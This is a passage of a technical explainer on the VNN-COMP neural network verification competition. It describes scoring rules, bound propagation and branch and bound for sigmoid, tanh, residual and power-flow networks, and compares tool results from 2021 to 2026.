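# VNN-COMP beyond ReLU: verifying sigmoid and tanh networks, residual networks and vision transformers

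## How the competition works and how a verifier bounds a network

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in a given set. Testing can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared software tools for this task every year since 2020. Most of its early benchmarks used networks whose only nonlinear part is the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many networks in use also contain smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, connections that skip over layers, or the attention mechanism of transformers. A tool that does well on ReLU networks may fail on these networks or be unable to load them.

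### A single instance

One of the networks in the 2021 edition has eight hidden layers of 200 ReLU units each. It takes a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, computes a score for each of the ten digits, and outputs the digit with the highest score. Suppose it correctly classifies a picture as a 7. A verifier then tries to prove that the output is still 7 when each pixel's value changes independently by up to 0.015 in either direction. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists 36 such pictures for this network, each with a time limit of five minutes. In the competition, a network, a specification and a time limit form an *instance*, and a set of related instances forms a *benchmark*.

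Written out, with x₀ for the original picture, ε for the radius, t for the right class and Nᵢ for the score of class i, the claim is that

Nₜ(x) > Nᵢ(x) for every i ≠ t and every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel.

Tools check the negation of the property, which is that the box around x₀ contains a picture on which another digit scores at least as high as the 7. Any such picture is a counterexample, and the instance is then *falsified* (SAT, for satisfiable, in the competition's reports). If a tool proves that no such picture exists, it reports the instance as *verified* (UNSAT). Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that failing to find a counterexample does not settle the instance. Ideally, a verifier is *sound*, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, and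 *complete*, meaning it would settle every instance given unlimited time.

### Rules and scoring

The 2020 edition was a friendly event without a winner. Teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 CPUs, so their timings were not comparable. Since 2021, the organisers have run all the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines of roughly equal cost. In 2022 this was about three dollars an hour, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). Each team chooses between a machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics card. Networks have also come as ONNX files since 2021, and specifications as VNN-LIB files. A second version of the VNN-LIB language arrived in 2026.

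*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current scoring. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn. The penalty was 100 points through 2022, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) records the increase. The 2023 competition also dropped a small bonus for the fastest tools. In 2021, a violation that a simple attack could find earned only one point.

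The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points there and multiply by 100. A tool's overall score is the sum over all benchmarks. These scores are easy to misread because they are relative to the best tool. If a benchmark has 200 instances and the best tool solves 20 without error, that tool gets 100 and a rival that solves 10 gets 50, even if neither solved the other 180. The normalisation also rewards breadth, since a tool that cannot load a benchmark gets zero for it. Brix and colleagues consider that bias a useful incentive but worry that it discourages new teams.

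The organisers scrutinise violations and proofs very differently. In 2021 a tool could report a violation without showing one, and the organisers settled disagreements by checking which tool was alone in its answer or outvoted. Since 2022 the tool has had to supply the violating input, which the organisers run through the network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another because of rounding. They published two rankings, one with a small numerical tolerance and one without. Under the 2026 rule the input must lie exactly inside the allowed set. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool's proof.

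A tool that claims a proof by reporting UNSAT needs no certificate, and it gets 10 points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Requiring checkable proofs is still a "longer term goal" in the 2026 report. Brix and colleagues had already noted that a program that always answered UNSAT immediately could never be caught on a benchmark with no falsifiable instances. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, is a milder case. It samples a network at many points, searches around the extremes it finds, and reports UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its author describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Even so, it has 204 UNSAT results in the regular-track statistics and only two incorrect results of any kind. "Verified" in a results table therefore means that a tool reported a proof and nobody refuted it. Two of the 2026 benchmarks, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, are designed to catch unsound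 tools, but both use only ReLU activations.

VNN-COMP has had two scored tracks since 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) explains that a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one team but fewer than half do. The regular track therefore reflects what the teams want to be scored on, which is related to what their tools can run. It grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 24 in 2026, while the extended track shrank from eight to six.

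### Why ReLU is convenient

A ReLU unit is made of two straight pieces that meet at zero. If the sign of its input is fixed, the unit either passes the input through or outputs zero, and both are linear. If the signs are fixed for all units, the whole network becomes a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and the claim is easy to check. Checking every combination of signs is therefore a complete method, but there can be too many combinations to go through. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives the number as up to 2ᴺ for N units, and the digit network above has N = 1,600.

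Practical verifiers avoid most of these cases by computing guaranteed bounds. If the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative over the whole box, the unit is *stable* and needs no further attention. For an unstable unit, whose input z ranges from some negative l to some positive u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines. The upper one joins the two ends of the graph:

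ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A *linear relaxation* bounds the ReLU between two lines. The lower line is αx, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. For an input x in [−1, 1], the upper line is (x + 1)/2. It touches the ReLU at both ends of the interval and is furthest from it at x = 0, where the line is at ½ and the ReLU is 0.

A toy network shows what happens next. It has one input x in [−1, 1], two hidden units, and the output

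f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½).

The claim is that f never exceeds 0.6. (This is true: f climbs to ½ at x = ½ and then falls back to zero.) Suppose first that the verifier tracks only the range of each unit. The first unit is at most 1 and the second at least 0, so f ≤ 1, which is too weak. *Bound propagation* does better because it keeps x in the expression. The first unit enters with a plus sign, so the verifier replaces it by its upper line. The second enters with a minus sign, so its lower line takes its place:

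f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − ½).

With α = 0 the bound is still 1. With α = ¼ the terms in x cancel and the bound becomes ¾. This is the best bound these lines can give, but it is still not enough.

The verifier then uses *branch and bound*, splitting the problem on the sign of the first unit's input. If x ≤ 0, both units output zero and f = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit is exactly x and needs no relaxation, and choosing α = ½ for the second gives f ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½. Both halves stay below 0.6, so one split proves the claim. If the verifier had failed to prove the claim on either half, it would have split that half on another unit, and continued until it proved every branch or found a counterexample.

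In a deep network, the substitution runs backwards from the output, layer by layer, until only a linear function of the pixels remains. That function reaches its worst-case value over the box when each pixel is at the less favorable end of its range. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced this method, called CROWN, which was never specific to ReLU. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to tune the slopes α, which were tuned by hand in the toy example.

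When plain bound propagation such as CROWN runs inside branch and bound, it cannot use the assumption made in splitting one unit to bound another. For example, if x and y both lie in [−1, 1] and the verifier splits a unit by assuming x − y ≥ 0, CROWN still bounds other units as if x − y could be negative. It may therefore keep exploring combinations of signs that no input can produce, and the search is no longer complete. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes these assumptions in the bounds by attaching an adjustable multiplier to each split. It ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a conventional linear programming solver, and it is complete once every unstable unit has been split.

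A verifier can also split the range of the inputs instead of the units. This works with any activation function and suits a controller with five inputs, but it is too slow for a picture with hundreds of pixels, so large image networks depend on splitting units. ReLU has the advantage there because each half of it is a straight line, while half of a sigmoid is still a curve. According to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), splitting such curved units can tighten the bounds but cannot give a complete method.

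### The tools

α,β-CROWN, from a team now led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is the approach just described, running on graphics cards. It has won every edition since 2021. Its bound propagation already handled sigmoids, residual connections and transformers in that year, but the team's own description in the 2023 report says that until then its branch and bound had worked for ReLU networks only. MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, came second in 2022, the one year it took part. It adds constraints that tie several units together, which tightens the relaxation, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) concentrates entirely on splitting ReLUs.

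Marabou, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford, competed from 2021 to 2024. It treats the network and the negated claim as one set of constraints and looks for a solution. It grew out of Reluplex, a procedure that first satisfies the linear constraints, then tries to repair any ReLU that the solution violates, and splits on the sign of its input when repairs fail. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, has taken part since 2023 and uses clause learning, a technique from solvers for logic problems. When a combination of splits leaves no possible solution, the solver records the conflict so as not to repeat it. This technique suits ReLUs because each has two states, like a true-or-false variable.

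The remaining three pass whole sets of inputs through the network. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, mostly uses zonotopes, symmetric many-sided shapes that require little computation. It supports many activation functions, but its team claims completeness only for ReLU networks. NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets, a more flexible kind of polytope, and can compute either the exact set of reachable outputs or a larger set that contains it. Since 2025 it has also had a statistical mode for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, combines star sets and zonotopes with splitting on the signs of ReLU inputs.

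nnenum and Marabou are the two most plainly built around ReLU. In 2022 nnenum could handle max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several values, only after converting it into several ReLU layers. For α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB the picture is mixed: both could bound other activations early on, but the search that made them complete relied on ReLU's two straight pieces.

### What appeared before 2022

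The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, already included a benchmark of fully connected sigmoid and tanh networks. Brix and colleagues include it in their year-by-year lists, but they also contrast the "simple" fully connected and convolutional networks of 2020 with the residual and U-Net architectures of 2022 (a U-Net labels an image pixel by pixel). That contrast can give the impression that everything beyond plain ReLU networks arrived in 2022.

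The 2021 edition had three relevant benchmarks, all described by Bak and colleagues. *eran* included a sigmoid network and a ReLU network, *cifar10_resnet* contained the first two residual networks, and *verivital* introduced max and average pooling. The 2022 edition added the U-Net and residual networks for the larger image sets CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Vision transformers followed in the 2023 benchmark *vit*.

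## Sigmoid and tanh networks

The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. It bends upward for negative x and downward for positive x, and its slope peaks at ¼ when x is zero. Tanh is the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Neither curve has a straight piece, so splitting a unit can shrink the gap between the curve and its bounding lines but can't close it, as it can for ReLU. Splitting may still prove a property that holds by a wide margin, but the search can run forever on one that only just holds. In practice the search stops at the time limit, so the outcome depends on how tight the lines are and how well the tool chooses its splits.

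### Lines around a curve

Bound propagation gives an interval [l, u] that contains the input of a sigmoid unit. If l ≥ 0, the sigmoid is concave on this interval, so the chord joining its endpoints is a lower bound and the tangent at any point in the interval is an upper bound. If u ≤ 0, the sigmoid is convex there, so the chord is an upper bound and any such tangent is a lower bound.

A range that crosses zero is harder, because the chord may cut through the curve. CROWN draws its upper line from the left end of the curve to the point d > 0 where the line just touches the curve:

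σ′(d)(d − l) = σ(d) − σ(l).

The verifier finds the touching point d by binary search. The lower line starts at the right end of the range and touches the curve at a negative point. If a touching point falls outside the range, the chord is a valid bound. On [−2, 2], the upper line touches the curve at about 0.92 and is at most about 0.055 above it.

DeepPoly, a related method from ETH Zurich, uses a rule for such ranges that takes less computation. Its upper line passes through the curve's right end and its lower line through the left end, and both lines use the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. On [−2, 2], the upper line is 0.34 above the curve at the left end.

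CROWN's lines are clearly better here for a single unit, but sometimes not for a whole network. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compare CROWN with DeepPoly on eight sigmoid and tanh networks. CROWN verifies more images on six networks and fewer on two, both with tanh. On one of these two, it verifies 18 of 100 images and DeepPoly verifies 38. Because the lines that fit one unit best do not always give the best bound at the output, α,β-CROWN tunes the tangent point by gradient steps, much as it tunes the slope α of a ReLU's lower line.

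Halving a sigmoid's input range cuts the gap between its linear bounds to roughly a quarter. On [0, 2], the chord is 0.690 at x = 1 and the tangent at that point is 0.731, so the gap there is about 0.041. If the verifier splits the range at 1 and draws new lines in each half, the gaps at the two midpoints are about 0.007 and 0.012.

### GenBaB: splitting curved units

VeriNet, a tool from Imperial College London, already split sigmoid and tanh units in 2020, but it depended on a commercial linear programming solver. GenBaB, a method by Shi and colleagues, does the splitting inside α,β-CROWN's bound propagation and also handles curves that are not S-shaped. α,β-CROWN has used it in the competition since 2023.

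Let h(x) be the margin that must stay positive, such as the correct digit's score minus the highest other score. If an initial run of bound propagation cannot prove that h(x) stays positive, GenBaB picks a unit to split.

Computing the true new bound for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. For each candidate unit it draws new lines for the two halves of the range. It then propagates the bound from the curve back to the curve's input z, reusing the stored results for everything closer to the output. This gives

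h ≥ A·z + c,

where c collects the contribution of all the other units. Normally the verifier would now have to work back through the remaining layers. GenBaB takes a shortcut. During the initial run it stored, for every unit, a lower and an upper bound on z written directly as linear functions of the pixels. It substitutes the lower one if A is positive and the upper one if A is negative, and evaluates the result at the worst point of the input box. The number it gets is the score for that half. An older heuristic for ReLU networks, BaBSR, stops at the previous layer and discards the linear term, which saves work but makes the estimate cruder.

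A ReLU has only one sensible place to split, at zero. For a curve the split point p can be anywhere between l and u, and GenBaB looks it up in a table that it prepares once per network. The table covers ranges between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. For each range it holds the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines:

∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dx + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dx.

Here the subscripts refer to the lines on the left and right parts. Filling the table took 49 seconds for the sigmoid and 55 for tanh. In the example above, splitting at 1 reduces the area from 0.081 to 0.0186. Splitting at the best point, near 1.07, only reduces it to 0.0183, so splitting in the middle is nearly optimal for a sigmoid on a range like this one.

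Each half then becomes a new open problem. In the left half, the unit's range is [l, p], so its lines are tighter. The assumption z ≤ p also rules out some inputs, and GenBaB uses this as β-CROWN does, by adding β(z − p) to h, with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive in the left half, so any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on h, and the verifier tunes β to raise that bound. In the right half, the term is β(p − z). To save time, GenBaB leaves the ranges of all other units unchanged. It then continues with ordinary branch and bound, processing many open problems at once on the graphics card.

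### Refinement from false counterexamples

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) describes a different approach by Marabou's developers. The method starts with a loose enclosure of each sigmoid, and the solver searches for a counterexample within these bounds. If the solver finds none, the property is proved. If it finds one, the verifier checks whether the values assigned to the sigmoids lie on the real curves. If they do not, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier adds tighter linear pieces around that point so that the solver cannot return it again.

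This is a standard technique in software verification, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It tightens an enclosure only where its looseness has produced a spurious counterexample, whereas GenBaB splits where it estimates the bound will improve most. This refinement does not restore completeness either, because the solver can keep finding new spurious points ever closer to the curve.

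### What splitting adds in experiments

Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB on eight networks for handwritten digits, using the first 100 test images and radii between 0.002 and 0.015. In the table, 6×100 means six layers of 100 units, and "conv." means a small convolutional network. PRIMA is an ETH Zurich method that bounds several units jointly. The last row gives the number of images on which a gradient-based attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can verify more than that.

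| Images verified | Sigmoid 6×100 | Sigmoid 6×200 | Sigmoid 9×100 | Sigmoid conv. | Tanh 6×100 | Tanh 6×200 | Tanh 9×100 | Tanh conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 30 | 43 | 38 | 30 | 38 | 39 | 18 | 16 |
| PRIMA | 53 | 73 | 56 | 51 | 61 | 68 | 52 | 30 |
| VeriNet | 65 | 81 | 56 | – | 31 | 30 | 16 | – |
| Marabou with refinement | 65 | 75 | 96 | 63 | – | – | – | – |
| CROWN | 53 | 63 | 49 | 65 | 18 | 24 | 44 | 55 |
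| α,β-CROWN, no splitting | 62 | 81 | 62 | 84 | 65 | 72 | 58 | 69 |
| GenBaB | 71 | 83 | 62 | 92 | 65 | 78 | 59 | 75 |
| Upper limit | 93 | 99 | 92 | 97 | 94 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

Marabou's count for the third network is 96 verified images, but the attack leaves at most 92 that could be verified. If both counts refer to the same images, at least four of the proofs are wrong.

Splitting verifies one to nine more images on six of the eight networks, but no more on sigmoid 9×100 and tanh 6×100. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds on those two are too loose for splitting to help, possibly because the networks were not trained to be robust. Tuning the lines matters more than splitting. On the first tanh network, α,β-CROWN without splitting verifies 47 more images than plain CROWN.

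Their second set of networks, for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, did have such training. The radius was 1/255 and the time limit was five minutes. They kept only images that plain CROWN could not verify and an attack could not break, so these results are for hard cases. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 units, GenBaB verified 58 of 100 images, compared with 28 without splitting. On a tanh network of the same size, it verified 49, compared with 25. The gain was smaller on larger networks. Splitting raised the count from 16 to 24 with 500 sigmoid units per layer, and from 6 to 10 with six layers of 100 tanh units.

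They also tested the parts of the method separately. With BaBSR adapted to curves and every split in the middle of the range, the number of verified images on the small sigmoid network rose from 28 to only 34. Adding GenBaB's way of choosing the unit raised it to 57, and the table of split points added one more. The table added at most one image on any of the six sigmoid and tanh networks, which fits the small difference in area calculated above. It helped more with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, raising the count on one network from 74 to 82.

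### Sigmoid in the competition: dist_shift

Tanh seems to have disappeared from the scored benchmarks. None of the overviews in the competition reports from 2023 to 2026 lists it, although the overview by Ladner and colleagues omits several benchmarks that were new in 2026. Sigmoids do appear, most regularly in the *dist_shift* and *nn4sys* benchmarks.

Marabou's team proposed dist_shift, which has 72 instances. In the 2023 report, Brix and colleagues describe the network as a generative model joined to a digit classifier. The generative model takes a picture and a short code for a distortion, here a shear that slants the digit, and produces the distorted picture, which the classifier must still recognise. Each specification fixes the picture and lets the code vary around a typical value. The reports give the input dimension as 792, presumably 784 pixels plus a code of eight numbers. Only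 those eight would then vary, few enough that a verifier could also split the inputs.

Generative models commonly use a sigmoid to keep each pixel between 0 and 1. In that case the curved units sit in the middle of the joined network, and any slack in their lines passes through the whole classifier. Even so, the benchmark turned out to be easy for most tools:

| Instances solved | dist_shift 2023 | dist_shift 2024 | nn4sys 2023 | nn4sys 2024 |
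|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 72 | 71 | 194 | 194 |
| PyRAT | 71 | 71 | 40 | 53 |
| NeuralSAT | 71 | – | 83 | – |
| Marabou | 60 | 69 | 34 | 24 |
| CORA | – | 71 | – | 2 |
| nnenum | – | – | 22 | 22 |
| NNV | 4 | 56 | 2 | – |

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, works with zonotopes. A dash means the main results table has no entry for the tool. In 2023 α,β-CROWN had just gained the ability to split sigmoids. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which are not described as having a comparable ability, solved only one instance fewer. On this evidence, splitting curved units contributed very little to the dist_shift scores.

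Small changes in the dist_shift results between years mean little. α,β-CROWN reported 67 proofs and 5 counterexamples in 2023, then 63 and 8 in 2024, so the instances probably differed. NNV's rise from 4 to 56 solved instances is real progress, since it had proved no instances in 2023. Ladner and colleagues report that by 2026 six tools solved all 72 instances, so dist_shift no longer separates the stronger tools.

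NeuralSAT was absent in 2024 because its output did not match the format the scoring script expected, and it placed last in the official ranking. Brix and colleagues also published a corrected ranking, in which it came second with 1113.1 of a possible 1200 points. It could not have reached that total without scoring on all twelve regular benchmarks, including these two.

### Sigmoid in the competition: nn4sys

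The α,β-CROWN team and researchers at Northeastern University proposed the nn4sys benchmark, whose networks replace parts of computer systems. Some predict where a database stores a record, others estimate how many rows a query will return, and others choose the bitrate for streaming video. The specifications limit the prediction error or require that a larger input produce a larger output. The original record-finding systems use one network's prediction to select the next network, an operation that verifiers handle badly, so the benchmark uses a single larger network instead.

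The spread between tools is much wider here. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances in both 2023 and 2024, while no other tool reached half. (The 2023 table also credits NNV with two correct counterexamples and eight wrong answers. Those two counterexamples are hard to reconcile with α,β-CROWN's 194 unpenalised proofs.)

The sigmoid is probably not the main reason nn4sys is difficult. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved 71 of the 72 dist_shift instances in 2023, so they could bound sigmoids well enough, but they solved only 40 and 83 nn4sys instances that year. The nn4sys networks have up to 37 million parameters, and Kaulen and colleagues write that the ones for query sizes and bitrates have a "relatively sophisticated internal structure". nnenum, which is built for ReLU networks, solved 22 nn4sys instances in each year, which suggests that some of the networks contain no sigmoid.

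The position of a sigmoid also matters. If it is the last operation and the specification only limits the output, the verifier can remove it and needs no relaxation. Because the sigmoid is always increasing, σ(z) ≤ 0.9 is equivalent to z ≤ ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The competition reports do not specify the sigmoid's position for nn4sys.

Other tools have since caught up considerably. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck solved 184 instances, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121. Vibecheck was new that year, and researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT ran on machines without a graphics card from 2023 to 2025 and on one with a graphics card in 2026, which may partly explain its rise from 53 solved instances.

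## Residual networks and general computation graphs

In a plain network, each layer takes only the previous layer's output as input. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block computes x + F(x), where F is a short stack of ordinary layers and a *skip connection* carries the block's input x unchanged to the addition. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train, but a verifier must then handle paths that split and later merge.

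### Bounds on a graph that forks

Suppose a residual block takes an input x in [−1, 1], computes g = −0.5x on one path, and outputs y = x + g. A tool that stores only the range of each value adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] to get [−1.5, 1.5] for y, which is three times too wide. The upper end would require x = 1 and g = 0.5 at the same time, but g is 0.5 only when x is −1. A tool that also stores the relation g = −0.5x gets y = 0.5x and the exact range [−0.5, 0.5]. In a deep ResNet, the error from separate ranges compounds because each block starts from ranges that the previous block has already widened.

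Bound propagation keeps x in the expression, but the basic version assumes that the layers form a chain. It replaces each layer with a linear function of the previous one, but in a branching graph a layer can take input from several earlier layers. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to any computation graph and released it as auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built.

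The library works backwards from the output, keeping one coefficient (in practice a matrix) for every value that still appears in the bound. It processes each operation only after all the operations that use its output, which is the order in which training software computes gradients. At each step, it replaces the operation's output with a linear function of the operation's inputs. If an input already has a coefficient from another path, the library adds the new one to it.

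A fork with a ReLU on one path shows why the addition matters. Let y = x − ReLU(x), again with x in [−1, 1]. The true range is [−1, 0], while separate ranges give [−2, 1]. For the upper bound, the skip path contributes a coefficient of 1 for x. The ReLU enters with a minus sign, so its lower line αx takes its place and contributes −α:

y ≤ (1 − α)x.

With α = 1 the two contributions cancel and the upper bound is 0. For the lower bound, the ReLU's upper line gives y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2, which is at least −1. Both bounds are exact, even though the line (x + 1)/2 fits the ReLU poorly in the middle of the range.

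Zonotope tools can also track how the two paths of a fork are related, because they write every value as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols. If x is ε, then g is −0.5ε and the sum is 0.5ε. The tool must still store the set for one path while it processes the other. nnenum added "some support for residual connections" only in 2026.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by flattening the graph. The TLLVerifyBench networks originally have several parallel paths, but the benchmark stacks these into one fully connected network so that more tools can load it. Most of the resulting weights are zero.

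### ResNets for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the first large ResNet benchmark in 2022. It had four networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and one for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The networks had between 11 and 21 layers and up to 286,820 ReLUs. Each input value could change by up to 1/255.

According to Müller and colleagues, the team trained these networks to be neither trivial nor impossible to verify. Training only for provable bounds gave inaccurate networks that even simple interval arithmetic could verify, while nobody could verify the networks trained only against attacks. The team therefore combined the two methods, with 95 or 99 percent of the weight on the provable bounds.

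It then filtered the images. On the network closest to the standard ResNet-18, 53% of test images were classified correctly, 39% also withstood an attack, and plain CROWN verified 30%. The instances for that network came from the 9% that withstood the attack but that CROWN could not verify. A score on this benchmark therefore measures performance on these harder images rather than on typical ones.

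The benchmark had 98 instances, with time limits of 200 to 300 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 69, MN-BaB 60 and VeriNet 48. MN-BaB and VeriNet also each found three counterexamples that the filtering attack had missed. Marabou's team listed the benchmark among those it entered, but the results do not include Marabou.

CGDTest, a program from the University of Waterloo, came second on points. It searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and cannot prove that a property holds. Its 95 accepted proofs and three penalties account for all 98 instances, so it evidently answered "verified" every time. Because the filter had removed nearly all violations, these answers earned it 89% of α,β-CROWN's score.

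The version in use since 2024 keeps two of the four CIFAR-100 networks and the TinyImageNet one. It has 200 instances for each image set and a limit of 100 seconds. For CIFAR-100, the team deliberately kept about 18% of instances with known counterexamples, which makes blanket answers like CGDTest's expensive. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Proofs + counterexamples, 2026 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
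|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 + 33 | 139 + 38 |
| Vibecheck | 125 + 33 | 139 + 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 + 33 | 100 + 36 |
| Bright | 89 + 33 | 104 + 36 |
| PyRAT | 88 + 31 | 75 + 35 |
| NNV | 93 + 12 | 80 + 10 |
| ACT | 35 + 14 | – |
| SuperSimple | 0 + 33 | 0 + 35 |
| n2v | 0 + 32 | 0 + 35 |

Bright comes from the University of Kent, ACT comes from the University of New South Wales, and n2v is a Python successor to NNV. The best tools solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 89% of the TinyImageNet instances. On CIFAR-100 they found 33 counterexamples, close to the roughly 36 that the team had left in. Most of the 40 instances that α,β-CROWN left open are therefore probably properties that hold but that it could not prove in time.

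SuperSimple, from RWTH Aachen University, is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without splitting. It solved 16.5% and 17.5% of the instances, all by finding counterexamples. These results may understate how useful bound propagation without splitting is on ResNets, because the benchmark excludes instances that plain CROWN can prove, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, so 100 seconds may not have been enough for α-CROWN.

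### Why size is a poor guide

VGGNet16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, about 36 times as many as the largest ResNet in the current benchmark. Yet in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGGNet16 instances, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Müller and colleagues list the ResNets at exactly four times the size given in the 2026 report. Their figures may be file sizes in megabytes, since a parameter usually takes four bytes.

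One reason is that the specifications vary widely in how much of the picture may change. An input consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each of 50,176 pixels. In 2022 the specifications allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to more than 95,000 of these numbers, but not to all of them, because that broke the public file parser. The 2026 description extends the range to all 150,528. When only one pixel varies, most units in the early layers receive a constant input and need no relaxation. That probably explains how nnenum, running only on CPU cores, settled 12 instances in 2022, three fewer than α,β-CROWN. Four verifiers found a counterexample to one instance in 2022 and none did in 2026, so the specifications may have changed.

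The ResNet and VGGNet16 percentages are not a fair comparison of difficulty. Nobody removed the easy VGGNet16 instances, and the average time limit is 20 minutes for VGGNet16 but 100 seconds for ResNet.

LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about the stability of a drone controller, uses a network with only 275 parameters and six inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool proved any.

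### ML4ACOPF: physics inside the graph

Grid operators solve a problem called AC optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand cheaply without overloading any line. It is slow to solve exactly, so researchers train networks to predict the solution. The ML4ACOPF benchmark, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, checks whether these predictions respect the physical constraints when demands vary from a profile with a known valid solution. Power must balance at each node, lines must not overload, and generator output and voltage must stay within their limits, with every violation below a set threshold.

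The predicting network uses only ReLUs, but the constraints do not. In the standard formula, the power entering a line between nodes i and j is

p = g·vᵢ² − vᵢvⱼ(g·cos θ + b·sin θ),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the voltages, θ is the difference in phase angle, and g and b are constants of the line. The first version of VNN-LIB had no sine or cosine, so the proposers built the constraint checks into the network as extra operations, including sigmoids. In the formula above, vᵢ and θ each appear twice, so the graph forks and rejoins at every line of the grid.

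A verifier needs linear bounds for each new operation. For a product xy with both factors in [−1, 1], the standard bounds come from multiplying quantities that cannot be negative. For example, (x + 1)(y + 1) ≥ 0 rearranges to the first of these four planes:

xy ≥ −x − y − 1  
xy ≥ x + y − 1  
xy ≤ x − y + 1  
xy ≤ −x + y + 1

Each plane agrees with the product at three of the square's corners. At the centre the product is 0, but the planes only bound it between −1 and 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. If the verifier splits x at zero, the largest gap between the upper and lower planes shrinks from 2 to 1. Splitting y as well reduces it to ½. GenBaB can make such splits because it treats a factor in a product much as it treats the input of a sigmoid.

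Tools need a separate rule for squares. If a tool treats x² as a product of two independent factors, the planes that bound the product can allow negative values such as −1. The tangent to the parabola at zero gives the bound x² ≥ 0.

On a short range, the verifier can bound a sine or cosine with chords and tangents. On [−0.5, 0.5], the tangent at zero gives an upper bound of 1 for the cosine, and the chord between the endpoints gives a lower bound of 0.878. Halving the range cuts the gap between the bounds from 0.12 to about 0.03. On a range that covers several full waves, straight-line bounds are hardly tighter than the constants −1 and 1, so the verifier has to narrow the range of the angle first.

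According to Brix and colleagues, only α,β-CROWN and Marabou entered ML4ACOPF in 2023. The α,β-CROWN team cited the benchmark as its example of what its new branch and bound had made possible. The current version of the benchmark dates from 2024 and has nine networks, 23 specifications and 69 instances, so counts from 2023 are not directly comparable.

In 2026 ML4ACOPF was part of the regular track. α,β-CROWN solved 68 instances, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48, PyRAT 40, NNV 19 and n2v 16. Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple gives a rough idea of what splitting contributes, since both use the auto_LiRPA library. α,β-CROWN proved 62 properties and SuperSimple 17, though some of that difference may again be due to SuperSimple's slower hardware.

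### Moving the specification out of the network

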